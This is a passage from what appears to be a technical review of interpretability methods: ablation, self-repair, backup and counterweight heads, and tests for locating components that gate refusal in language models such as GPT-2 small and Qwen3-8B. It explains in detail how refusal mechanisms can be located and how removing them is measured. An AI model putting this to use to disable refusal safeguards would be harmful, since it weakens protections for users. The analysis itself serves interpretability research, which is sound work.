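Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to some dose, but the researcher does not choose which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m is 4. On the true statement Δ is −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself gives. On the false statement Δ is 4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

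Mean ablation does better on average, because its dose centres on zero over a balanced set of statements. But the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations lie close together, and in this study it reached 5.1 in size. Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses for two name movers in GPT-2 small and found that the mean-ablation dose fell outside −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and for 8 per cent with head 9.9. Resample ablation with another statement from the same task gives a dose near 1 if the two statements have the same truth value, which changes very little, and a dose near −1 if they have opposite truth values.

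Some of the token-to-token variation that earlier researchers saw may therefore come from unequal doses. This is plausible but still a conjecture for ordinary text, which has no natural partner prompt to define the scale.

To find out how later units respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and measured each unit's contribution to the verdict at that dose. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run with a matching dose, and recorded how much the margin between right and wrong answers fell. Unlike Rushing and Nanda's direct effect, this includes whatever later components do with the unit's output. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line,

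E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, when the core carries no information about which statement is true. The slope γ measures how strongly and in which direction the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning that its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. Units with a positive slope, which they call relays, pass the core's signal on and contribute less when that signal weakens.

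The table gives the values on the fitted lines for the counterweight that the paper features in each model. The values are in logits, averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Neuron | Signal intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | L23.n8972 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38.n7088 | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L27.n13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
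| Mistral-7B | L31.n8773 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

With the signal removed, all four neurons still oppose the right verdict, but less than before. The neuron in Qwen opposes it by 1.16 logits less. That neuron has not taken over the core's job, though someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would record the change as compensation. Three of the four come to support the verdict as the signal reverses, and the one in Qwen does so only at a stronger dose than the table covers.

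Of the 81 later units, 52 had reliably negative slopes, meaning they counteracted the intervention, and 16 had reliably positive slopes, meaning they added to the damage. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues finalized the list of 81 before running any intervention, which protects against picking units because they happened to respond.

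The straight line is a good approximation but not exact. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at ½ and −½, where it was typically off by 9 per cent of a unit's total range. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the new points with about a quarter of the squared error, and a slightly curved line did better still. The measured response is smooth and nearly straight between −1 and 1, and it flattens out beyond that range for most units. The line describes averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, so the response could look smooth even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

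Ahmad and colleagues have two further reasons to think that the slopes are a property of the model and not an effect of the intervention. They calculated from the weights alone how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, although the match could not predict the slope's sign. The match also predicted the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it is not specific to the slope. The base versions of the same models, from before instruction tuning, contained counterweights that responded in the same way, which suggests that the counterweights come from pretraining.

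Normalisation explained very little of this. Ahmad and colleagues checked the featured neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found that rescaling could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in any of them. A positive scaling factor also cannot turn a unit that opposes the verdict into one that supports it. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30 per cent, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced an activation with another of natural size. That replacement would not be expected to shrink the final vector, and in some conditions the vector grew. They accept that experiments that delete a component outright need to control for normalisation separately.

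### Dormant backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the indirect object task, where the idea of backup heads began. They changed the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small and measured the published circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which suppresses names that other heads have promoted, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Wang and colleagues had listed five of the seven as backups. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was active all along.

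This conflicts with the idea that a backup does nothing until it is needed, but most of the earlier evidence is consistent with both views. Comparing an intact model with an ablated one gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. If removing the name movers counts as a dose of zero and leaving them intact as a dose of one, the rise in head 10.6 from 0.07 to 0.21 fits a line with an own contribution of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14. It fits a sudden switch equally well. The toy model from McGrath and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They wrote replacement as a switch, but the function f = u − x also gives zero when x is intact and u when x is gone, with a gradual change in between. Telling a gradual response from a switch requires removing only part of the signal.

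The two accounts also overlap more than their names suggest. One neuron in Mistral, L24.n4907, has an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. On the fitted line, it contributes about 0.002 logits in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. Anyone who measured only those two states would call it a dormant backup. But the line implies that in the intact model, the neuron's support from other sources and its opposition to the core happen to cancel, so a contribution near zero does not show that a unit is idle. It is also a stretch to say that this neuron releases an opposition, since its net contribution never opposed the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so the definition covers some units that most researchers would call backups with a gradual response.

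On this reading, the dose account and the iterative inference hypothesis can both be true. A later head would have a negative slope if it did less the more clearly an earlier head had finished the task. L21H1 behaves like this, as its contribution fell in proportion to how much of its own output it received. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that compensation rose roughly in line with the size of the lost effect, although they compared different prompts rather than varying the loss within one prompt.

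The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as the example of a dormant backup, but its slope in the dose experiment was only −0.012, less than two standard errors from zero. Differences between the experiments could explain this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the primary name movers as a set, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only two and left the third, 10.0, free to respond. If head 10.6 responds only when all three have failed, changing two would not reveal it. The experiments also measured different quantities, a direct contribution in one and a total effect in the other. When Ahmad and colleagues instead used the reference from their true-or-false experiments, all ten heads had slopes reliably different from zero. It is still unclear whether head 10.6 is dormant or only weakly coupled.

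Another exception shows how one later head can hide the response of another. The response of head 11.10, which also suppresses names, first fell and then rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 received most of the signal through head 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. A unit that seems not to follow the line may therefore be responding to another component that the researcher has not controlled.

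Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a unit that ignores the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They call this "genuine gating", meaning that a backup switches on, not that a component gates refusal. Their main experiments cover one task, in which they read the verdict from a single token, and units whose weights can be interpreted. They leave open whether their results hold when a model writes longer text.

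The size of the effect is uncertain too. Fully reversing the signal in Llama caused a loss of about two logits per statement, and the strongest counterweight offset about 0.06 of that. At least in this model, the line describes how certain units respond, but those units may account for only a small part of the compensation. For refusal, Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that existing counterweights could cause a partial recovery after someone removes a refusal direction, but they did not test this.

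## Which conclusions about a gate does compensation undermine?

Compensation mainly undermines conclusions that a component is not a gate. If a researcher removes a component and the model still refuses, that component may have been producing the refusal in the intact model. Compensation is much less likely to explain a large and specific loss of refusal, because it usually makes a component look less important than it was. But even a large loss doesn't show that the component was the only gate, or what it normally does.

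### Preemption and overdetermination

Ablation relies on the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this idea in 1973, in which one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation but that causation could also occur without it. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees this and holds fire. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed him, so the death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, even though that shot caused it. Philosophers call this preemption.

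In overdetermination, both causes act. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so removing just one would not have prevented the break. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a house that burns down after a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike, and applies the point to language models. Some activations may have played a part in a behaviour even if changing them makes no difference to it.

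Yetman adds that researchers have an advantage over fire investigators because they can rerun a model on the same input and remove a different candidate cause each time. If the behaviour survives each removal, Yetman takes it to be overdetermined. This doesn't quite follow, because the house would also burn down in both reruns if an arsonist, rather than the grease or the lightning, had started the fire. Establishing overdetermination also requires removing both candidates together.

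Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which the primary component produces the effect and its activity keeps the backup's contribution small. Methods that ablate one component at a time can therefore miss redundant causes, and Mueller expects them to miss many more components than researchers assume. On this account, a single ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup, but this requires the backup to be imperfect, since with a perfect backup, removing the primary component would change nothing. Wang and colleagues found the name movers in GPT-2 small through the heads' direct effects. Ablation alone would have been a poor way to find them, since removing all three changed little.

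Overdetermination could arise in a network through saturation, when two neurons both push a third towards its maximum activation and either one alone gets it most of the way there. Removing one then makes little difference, although both were active. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in these models often add up, so that each component makes a measurable difference by itself.

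Whether a cause passes the test can also depend on what replaces it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie's alternative was to give nothing, Bob would have survived Jane's half dose, so his death depends on Julie. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, so his death depends on neither woman. The replacement value in an ablation corresponds to Julie's alternative. A replacement that carries half of the original signal may leave refusal in place when removing the signal completely would have stopped it.

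### AND, OR and additive circuits

Whether removing one component reveals its role depends on how its output combines with those of other components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of combination, which it calls AND, OR and ADDER gates. "Gate" here has its engineering sense of a rule that combines inputs, and doesn't mean a component that gates refusal. One of the two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda is an AND gate, where removing any one input stops the effect. The other is an OR gate, where removing one input does nothing while another remains. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount to the effect, and removing an input takes away that amount.

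This matters for automated searches, which try to find the small set of connections that performs a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such search, ACDC, which works backwards from a model's output. It replaces the activation passing along one connection with the activation from a contrasting prompt. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, the search deletes the connection permanently and moves to the next.

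Suppose such a search reaches an OR combination with two inputs. Removing the first changes nothing, because the second still produces the effect, so the search deletes the first. Removing the second now stops the effect, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only the input that the search happened to test second.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. The MLP layer computed

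1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. With both heads outputting 1, ACDC found one of them. A second method, which learns which components to keep, also found one, along with several parts that were not needed. A third method scores heads by their gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, and it found neither. When both heads output 1, a tiny change in either leaves the result at exactly 1.

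Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is general. Searches that remove activations can recover complete additive and AND combinations, but at most part of an OR combination. Searches that run the contrasting prompt and restore activations from the original one recover complete OR combinations but at most part of an AND, as Heimersheim and Nanda also found with their toy circuits.

Chen and colleagues looked for these combinations in a trained model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They classed a connection as OR if restoring connections identified it but removing connections did not. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. For AND connections, removing one had about as much effect as removing two, whereas for additive connections, removing two had much more effect. This is partly a consistency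 check, because the classification already depended on how the model responded to removals.

The result does bear on Mueller's doubt about overdetermination. Cutting a connection changes what the receiver gets but leaves the other senders' inputs as they were, so it should not activate a dormant backup among them. If removing one connection makes little difference, the other inputs were probably already sufficient. However, the result comes from a small model, GPT-2 small. In the same study, additive combinations also contributed much more to the output than AND or OR combinations did, so removing one connection at a time may reveal much of what matters on this task.

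Chen and colleagues compared the connections with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described and found that the inputs to each OR combination almost always had the same function. Different searches can therefore find different members of a redundant group. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the circuits. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect object task, two ACDC runs that only removed activations differed by about 127 more connections, on average, than two runs that also restored them. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 510 connections.

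There are too many combinations of connections to solve this by testing them all. Conmy and colleagues counted about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, which makes about 512 million pairs, before considering larger groups.

### Three circuits with the same result

These toy circuits, with invented numbers, show what a single ablation can leave undecided. M is the refusal margin, or how far refusing is ahead of answering, and the model refuses if M is above 0. P is the component under test, and ablation sets it to 0. Circuit A has a backup component B, circuit B has a counterweight N, and in circuit C nothing responds to P.

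| | Circuit A: backup | Circuit B: counterweight | Circuit C: minor contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | M = −1 + P + B | M = 2 + P + N | M = 2 + P |
| Later component | B = max(0, 3 − P) | N = −0.75P | None |
| Intact model | −1 + 4 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| P removed | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Direct effect of P | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 3 | 0 |

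In all three circuits, removing P lowers the margin from 3 to 2 and the model still refuses, so a researcher who measures only the output cannot tell them apart. Comparing the change with P's direct effect separates circuit C from the other two, but distinguishing A from B requires a further intervention, such as removing both components or only part of P.

Circuit A is a case of preemption, and Lewis's solution to the assassins example applies to it. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis counted a chain of such dependences as causation. The direct effect is similar because it holds later components at their values in the intact model. In circuit A, this keeps the backup at 0, so removing P's contribution leaves a margin of −1 and the model answers, which means that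 P caused the refusal by this standard.

Circuit B also gives a figure of −1 if N stays at −3, but here that is misleading. N opposes refusal only because P is active, so three of P's four units offset opposition that P itself causes. Mueller discusses the similar case of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Each step in a causal chain can therefore depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first.

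Showing that a head changes an amplifier, and separately that the amplifier changes refusal, does not establish that the head changes refusal. Mueller cites conditions under which the two steps do combine. One sufficient set requires that the intermediate component lies on every path from the first component to the last, and that the first can produce every value the intermediate one can take. Individual heads are unlikely to meet these conditions because many routes through a transformer bypass any given head, so a claim that a head gates refusal needs a separate measurement of the head's effect on refusal.

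Compensation is also easier to detect in the toy circuits than it would be in a real gate. In circuits A and B, P has a direct effect of 4, but removing it lowers the margin by only 1, which is a sign that something has compensated. The head that Frank identifies as a gate in Qwen3-8B, however, has almost no direct effect. If P's four units of support reached the margin through amplifiers, its direct effect would be about 0. Removing P would still lower the margin by 1, so comparing the two numbers would not reveal the compensation.

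### When removal changes little

Circuit A shows that a component can be a gate even if ablating it leaves refusal unchanged. P supplies all of the support for refusal in the intact model, and the model refuses without P only because the backup becomes active. In circuit C, refusal is unchanged because P contributes little. In both cases, P was not necessary for refusal on that prompt and under that ablation. This is enough to determine whether disabling P alone would stop refusal, but not how the intact model comes to refuse.

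Compensation only sometimes undermines the conclusion "the change was small, so the component is minor." Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The toy circuits suggest that the answer depends on what later components were doing before the ablation. In circuit B, the counterweight already cancels three quarters of P's support in the intact model, so P makes a net difference of 1 and it is reasonable to call it minor. In circuit A, the backup adds nothing until P is removed, so calling P minor would be wrong. If the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found on true-or-false statements are also typical of refusal, small effects will be a better guide to importance than the usual picture of dormant backups implies.

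A component can also have a small effect on the output because it acts several steps earlier. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small model. Mueller and several colleagues had earlier found a feature (a pattern of activation extracted with a second network) that promotes the next item in a sequence such as a numbered list. Their circuit showed nothing feeding into this feature because they had searched only for effects on the final prediction. Mueller then searched for effects on the feature's own activation and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. A search for a refusal gate that measures only the output could miss early steps in the same way.

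### When removal changes a lot

Compensation usually makes measured effects smaller. If removing a component lowers the refusal margin by 4 after later components have restored 1, the component originally contributed 5. So if refusal stops when a researcher removes a head, self-repair is no reason to dismiss the result. Dyrkolbotn makes a similar point about the general test for causes, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause. The test misses some causes, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong about the ones it identifies.

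One exception is overcorrection, in which later changes restore more than the removed head contributed. If the backup in circuit A supplied 5 units instead of 3 when P was gone, removing P would raise the refusal margin from 3 to 4, and P would appear to suppress refusal even though it supports it.

Unnatural activations can cause the opposite error, because later components may fail for reasons unrelated to what the ablated component did. For example, zero ablation could break refusal by removing the constant part of a head's output, even if the head carries no information about whether a request is harmful. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the intervention.

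The loss therefore has to be specific. If the model can no longer write coherent text, its failure to refuse is little evidence of a gate. The evidence is stronger if the model still answers harmless requests normally and removing comparable components does not have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise recommends control interventions on unrelated states and tests on new families of prompts. Removing a gate should make its amplifiers less active, so some loss in later components is expected. The controls help to separate that loss from general damage.

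Even a large and specific effect from ablating a component does not support the conclusion that it is the only gate. Suppose the refusal margin is M = −3 + P + Q, where two components contribute P = 3 and Q = 3. The intact margin is 3, and removing either component lowers it to 0, which stops refusal, so both are necessary. Removing either component would also stop refusal if the two did different jobs and refusal needed both. A backup could exist but be too weak to restore refusal alone. And a component that is necessary for refusing prompts about weapons might have no role in refusing prompts about fraud.

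If removing a component stops refusals, it takes still more evidence to conclude that the component's normal job is to trigger them. An ablation shows what the rest of the model does without a component, not what the component contributes when it is present. Yetman notes that one internal state can carry information about several things at once, so it may be unclear which loss changed the behaviour. For example, a head might encode both that a request is harmful and that the text is a request at all. Removing it would stop refusals, but so would removing a head that encoded only that the text is a request.

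Yetman describes a partial check proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information other than what the intervention targets from the model's activations. If the probe still works after the intervention, that other information is probably intact. If it fails, the two kinds of information may be inseparable at that point in the model, and the ablation cannot show which one mattered.

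A narrow set of prompts makes this worse. Mueller imagines two components that help a model predict country names, one by detecting geographical terms and the other by detecting political terms. On questions where the two kinds of term appear together, the components would have nearly the same effect. Similarly, if all the harmful prompts in a study mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, a weapon detector could be mistaken for a harm detector.

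### What a yes-or-no score hides

Counting refusals can miss a component's effect even when nothing compensates for its removal. Suppose four harmful requests have refusal margins of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 6, and removing a component lowers each margin by 1. The model still refuses three of the four. A researcher who tested only the last two requests would see no change, and the component would seem to do nothing. If every request had a margin below 1, the model would stop refusing altogether and the component would seem decisive. The change in the count depends on how close the chosen prompts are to the threshold as well as on what the component contributes.

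Dyrkolbotn's poison example has the same problem. It seems odd to say that Jane caused Bob's death if she gave him 1 per cent of a lethal dose, and equally odd to deny it if she gave him 99 per cent, but there is no obvious threshold between the two. Dyrkolbotn solves this by counting a contribution of any size as a cause. For refusal, this means reporting the change in the margin alongside the count.

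Probabilities can also hide a loss in the margin. Suppose the model is choosing between one refusing token and one answering token, and the margin is the difference between their logits. If the margin falls from 3 to 2, the probability of refusing drops from about 95 to 88 per cent, but if it falls from 8 to 7, the probability stays above 99.9 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a related recommendation, to prefer the difference between two tokens' logits to the raw probability of one token.

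Mueller argues that overdetermination can be a problem even in networks with continuous quantities. Each redundant cause should show up as a partial effect, but redundancy can make those effects very small, and researchers then apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit. In the toy circuits, measuring the margin solves the problem of the yes-or-no score but doesn't remove the effect of the backup. In circuit C, P looks redundant if one counts refusals, but the margin correctly shows that it contributes 1. In circuit A, the margin also falls by only 1, although P contributes 4.

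### Does imperfect repair preserve the ranking?

Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance about circuit searches, which have to identify the important components but don't need the exact size of each effect. A few components matter much more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so even a large proportional reduction in the measured effects should rarely change which components rank highest.

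If a component contributes d and later components restore a share r of it, ablation measures d(1 − r). If one component contributes 20 times as much as another and only the larger contribution is repaired, the larger one still ranks first as long as repair stays below 95 per cent. If it contributes four times as much, the two tie at 75 per cent repair, as P in circuit A and P in circuit C do.

Rushing and Nanda recognise that the argument has limits. Repair can be complete or excessive, perhaps on certain narrow sets of prompts or with certain kinds of ablation. If its extent differs between components, a search may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. Refusal studies often use narrow sets of prompts, and often test whether one named component is a gate. A roughly correct ranking of all the other components does little to settle that. The uneven distribution of direct effects also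 doesn't help to find a gate that has almost no direct effect.

Mueller objects to another possible defence, accepting that a search will miss a few components, because the omissions may not be random. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and a search that removes one component at a time would then consistently under-report those behaviours. If refusal is one of them, its components would be among those the search is most likely to miss.

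## Which tests can tell a gate with a backup from a component that does not matter?

Removing the component P lowers the refusal margin M from 3 to 2 in all three toy circuits. To tell the circuits apart, a researcher has to intervene again, either on P by a different amount or on the later component that responds to it. The table shows the resulting margins, with "partner" meaning the backup in circuit A and the counterweight in circuit B.

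| Intervention | Circuit A: backup | Circuit B: counterweight | Circuit C: minor contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove P, hold the partner at its intact value | −1 | −1 | No partner |
| Remove the partner alone | 3 | 6 | No partner |
| Remove both | −1 | 2 | No partner |
| Halve P | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Removing both components stops refusal only in circuit A. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which component is the backup, or whether there is one.

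### Removing a second component

Conditional co-ablation, a method from 2026, searches for the partner. The researcher starts with a component or group of components that seems to matter, called the primary set S. The method then ablates every other component u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already gone. The score is the growth in u's effect:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model).

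E measures the size of a change in the logits. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. A shift that moves every logit equally has size zero.

Measurements of the intact model may not be enough to identify a backup. Suppose the score of an answer depends on q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the activation of a dormant backup. Another component, n, has no influence on the answer. In the intact model, b and n both equal 1. Because q is also 1, the term containing b is zero, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect, just as with n. The two components therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and no metric based only on these can rank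 one above the other. When the primary set is removed, q becomes 0 and the score depends entirely on b.

The paper that introduced the method tested it on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already documented eight backups. Removing the three primary name movers together lowered the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups while leaving the name movers in place lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head singly (0.67). For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum of the individual losses.

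Removing the backups lowered the margin by 0.30 with the name movers present and by 1.02 with them absent. As a group, the backups therefore already supported the right name in the intact model, and their support more than tripled when the name movers were gone. If they had mainly been counterweights opposing the name, removing them from the intact model would have raised the margin. About half of the margin remained after all eleven heads were removed, so other components must also support the answer.

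The developers then checked whether the score could pick out the eight backups among the 141 heads outside the primary set. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model gave 0.665. Ranking them by the damage from removing each one after the name movers were gone, without subtracting the damage in the intact model, gave 0.758, so the subtraction matters too. The top of the score's ranking is less reliable than the AUC suggests, with four of the eight backups in the first eight places and six in the first twenty.

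Backups are rarely as well hidden in practice as the one in the proof. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. The developers therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five dormant heads, based on where the heads attend, what they copy and how little they contribute. On this list, the co-ablation score reached 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

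The result depends heavily on the choice of primary set. As a control, the developers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the logits and their depth in the model. With these as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40 on two fresh sets of prompts, below chance. A study of refusal would need the same control, because the researcher doesn't yet know whether the supposed gate is the right component to remove. If removing an equally damaging random head makes other heads' effects grow just as much, the growth is weak evidence about the gate.

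Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The developers compared each head's score with the amount of repair it carried in twelve further tests, covering four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12. The score is therefore better for listing candidates than for estimating how much each one compensates.

The supposed gate may still matter even if no candidate's effect grows. The scan may have covered only attention heads when the backup is an MLP layer. There may also be two backups, each able to replace the gate alone. Removing the gate and one backup would then change nothing, because the other backup would take over, so the test would have to remove all three to reveal the backups.

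A high score can also mislead. E does not distinguish changes that help refusal from changes that harm it, so a counterweight can sometimes score like a backup. In the toy circuits, the squared change in the margin can stand in for E. Removing the backup in circuit A changes the margin by 0 in the intact model and by 3 after P is gone, so its score is 9. In circuit B the two changes are 3 and 0, so the counterweight scores −9. But suppose the constant in circuit B is −0.5 instead of 2, and the counterweight is N = 2.5 − 0.75P. The intact margin is still 3, and removing P still lowers it to 2. N now contributes −0.5 in the intact model and 2.5 when P is gone, so it scores 6. Removing both components stops refusal, as it would with a backup. However, removing N alone raises the margin to 3.5, which is a clue that N is a counterweight.

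This could happen in a real model. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe start to support the verdict when the signal is reversed strongly enough, and zero ablation can reverse a signal by accident. Repeating the test with a milder replacement than zero would help rule this out.

### Freezing and path patching

Freezing a component means holding it at the value it had before an earlier edit, so that it cannot respond. With P removed, the further loss from freezing a later component u measures how much repair u was supplying:

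repair carried by u = M(P removed) − M(P removed, u frozen).

In both circuit A and circuit B, this is 2 − (−1) = 3. Freezing therefore shows that a later component responds to P, which rules out circuit C, but it doesn't show how that component responds.

The size of the loss is also a poor guide to which heads are the backups. In GPT-2 small, with the name movers removed, freezing the eight documented backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight heads selected because their activity followed that of the name movers reduced it by 1.97, more than three times the loss from freezing the documented backups, although only three of these eight were documented backups. Freezing random sets reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

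A researcher can freeze the normalisation in the same way, by recording the scaling factors in an intact run and reusing them in the ablated one. This removes the repair due to rescaling and leaves the repair due to other components. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth with the scaling factors frozen. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Most of the backups' growth therefore did not come from rescaling, which had made the backups slightly harder to distinguish from other heads.

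A researcher learns little from these measurements about how a gate with almost no direct effect influences refusal. Path patching can test whether the gate works through particular amplifiers. Wang and colleagues used it to measure heads' effects on the logits, but the receivers can also be other heads. The researcher runs the original prompt with the sending head's output taken from an alternative prompt and all other heads frozen, and records the inputs the chosen receivers would get. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, gives the receivers these inputs, and lets everything after them respond. The change in the final margin is the effect that travels from the sender to those receivers without passing through any other head.

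For refusal, the sender would be the head thought to be the gate, and the receivers would be its amplifiers. A large effect through the amplifiers supports the claim that the head controls them. If the head has a large total effect but little of it passes through the amplifiers, the head affects refusal mainly in some other way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish mediation, in which A affects the output through B, from calibration, in which A affects the output directly and B adjusts the result. Path patching can, because A has a direct connection to the output only in calibration.

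Most applications follow one connection at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to whole routes through the network. When several later components read the same earlier output, the method gives each of them a separate copy, so every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. The researcher can then change the input to only one route. This corresponds to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect. The number of routes grows very quickly with depth, but a few fairly short ones often account for most of the effect.

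Path patching, like freezing, cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Suppose a researcher changes P to 0 only on the route to its partner, while P still adds 4 to the margin directly. The backup in circuit A responds by adding 3, and the counterweight in circuit B stops subtracting 3, so the margin is 6 in both. Path patching can show that the partner responds to P and how much that response changes the output, but telling the two circuits apart still requires removing the partner on its own.

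### Activation interchange

The tests so far only remove a signal, while activation interchange also inserts one. Frank swaps a single head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one. Inserting the harmless activation into the sensitive run tests whether the head's signal is necessary, and inserting the sensitive activation into the harmless run tests whether it is sufficient. Frank scores each swap by how it changes the likelihood of matched continuations. He calls a positive effect in both directions a trigger signature, but adds that it doesn't show that the head alone determines what the model writes.

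Inserting the signal can reveal a gate that removing it does not. If P is 0 on the harmless prompt, the necessity test is the same as removing P, and the margin falls by 1 in all three toy circuits. The circuits are defined only for a harmful prompt, so for the sufficiency test we also assume that the backup in circuit A is inactive on harmless prompts. Inserting P then raises the margin by 4 in circuit A. In circuit B the counterweight responds to the inserted signal, so the margin rises by only 1, as it does in circuit C.

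Chen and colleagues found that restoring activations identifies every component in an OR combination, while removing them identifies every component in an AND combination. On this view, a head with low necessity and high sufficiency may have a backup, and one with high necessity and low sufficiency may need a partner to be active at the same time. But Frank treats necessity with little sufficiency as a sign of an amplifier, so that pattern alone can't show whether a head is an amplifier or one of two gates that must both be active for refusal.

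The two tests also need comparable thresholds. Chen and colleagues warn that if the search by removal keeps many more connections than the search by restoration, connections that only add their contributions will look like parts of an AND combination, so they make both searches return about the same number. For single heads, the equivalent would be to measure both effects against the same gap between the two prompts and report their sizes as well as their signs.

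Interchange can only identify a gate among the heads it tests. Frank screened all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B by direct effect, chose ten using a second intervention, and then ran interchange on those ten. L17.H17 showed the strongest trigger signature. The three core amplifiers stayed at the top of the earlier ranking when Frank used more prompts, but about half of the heads in places 7 to 20 changed with the set of prompts, so some of the ten candidates were chosen partly because of the prompts. A dormant backup was unlikely to be among the ten, because it has little effect in the intact model.

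### Graded doses

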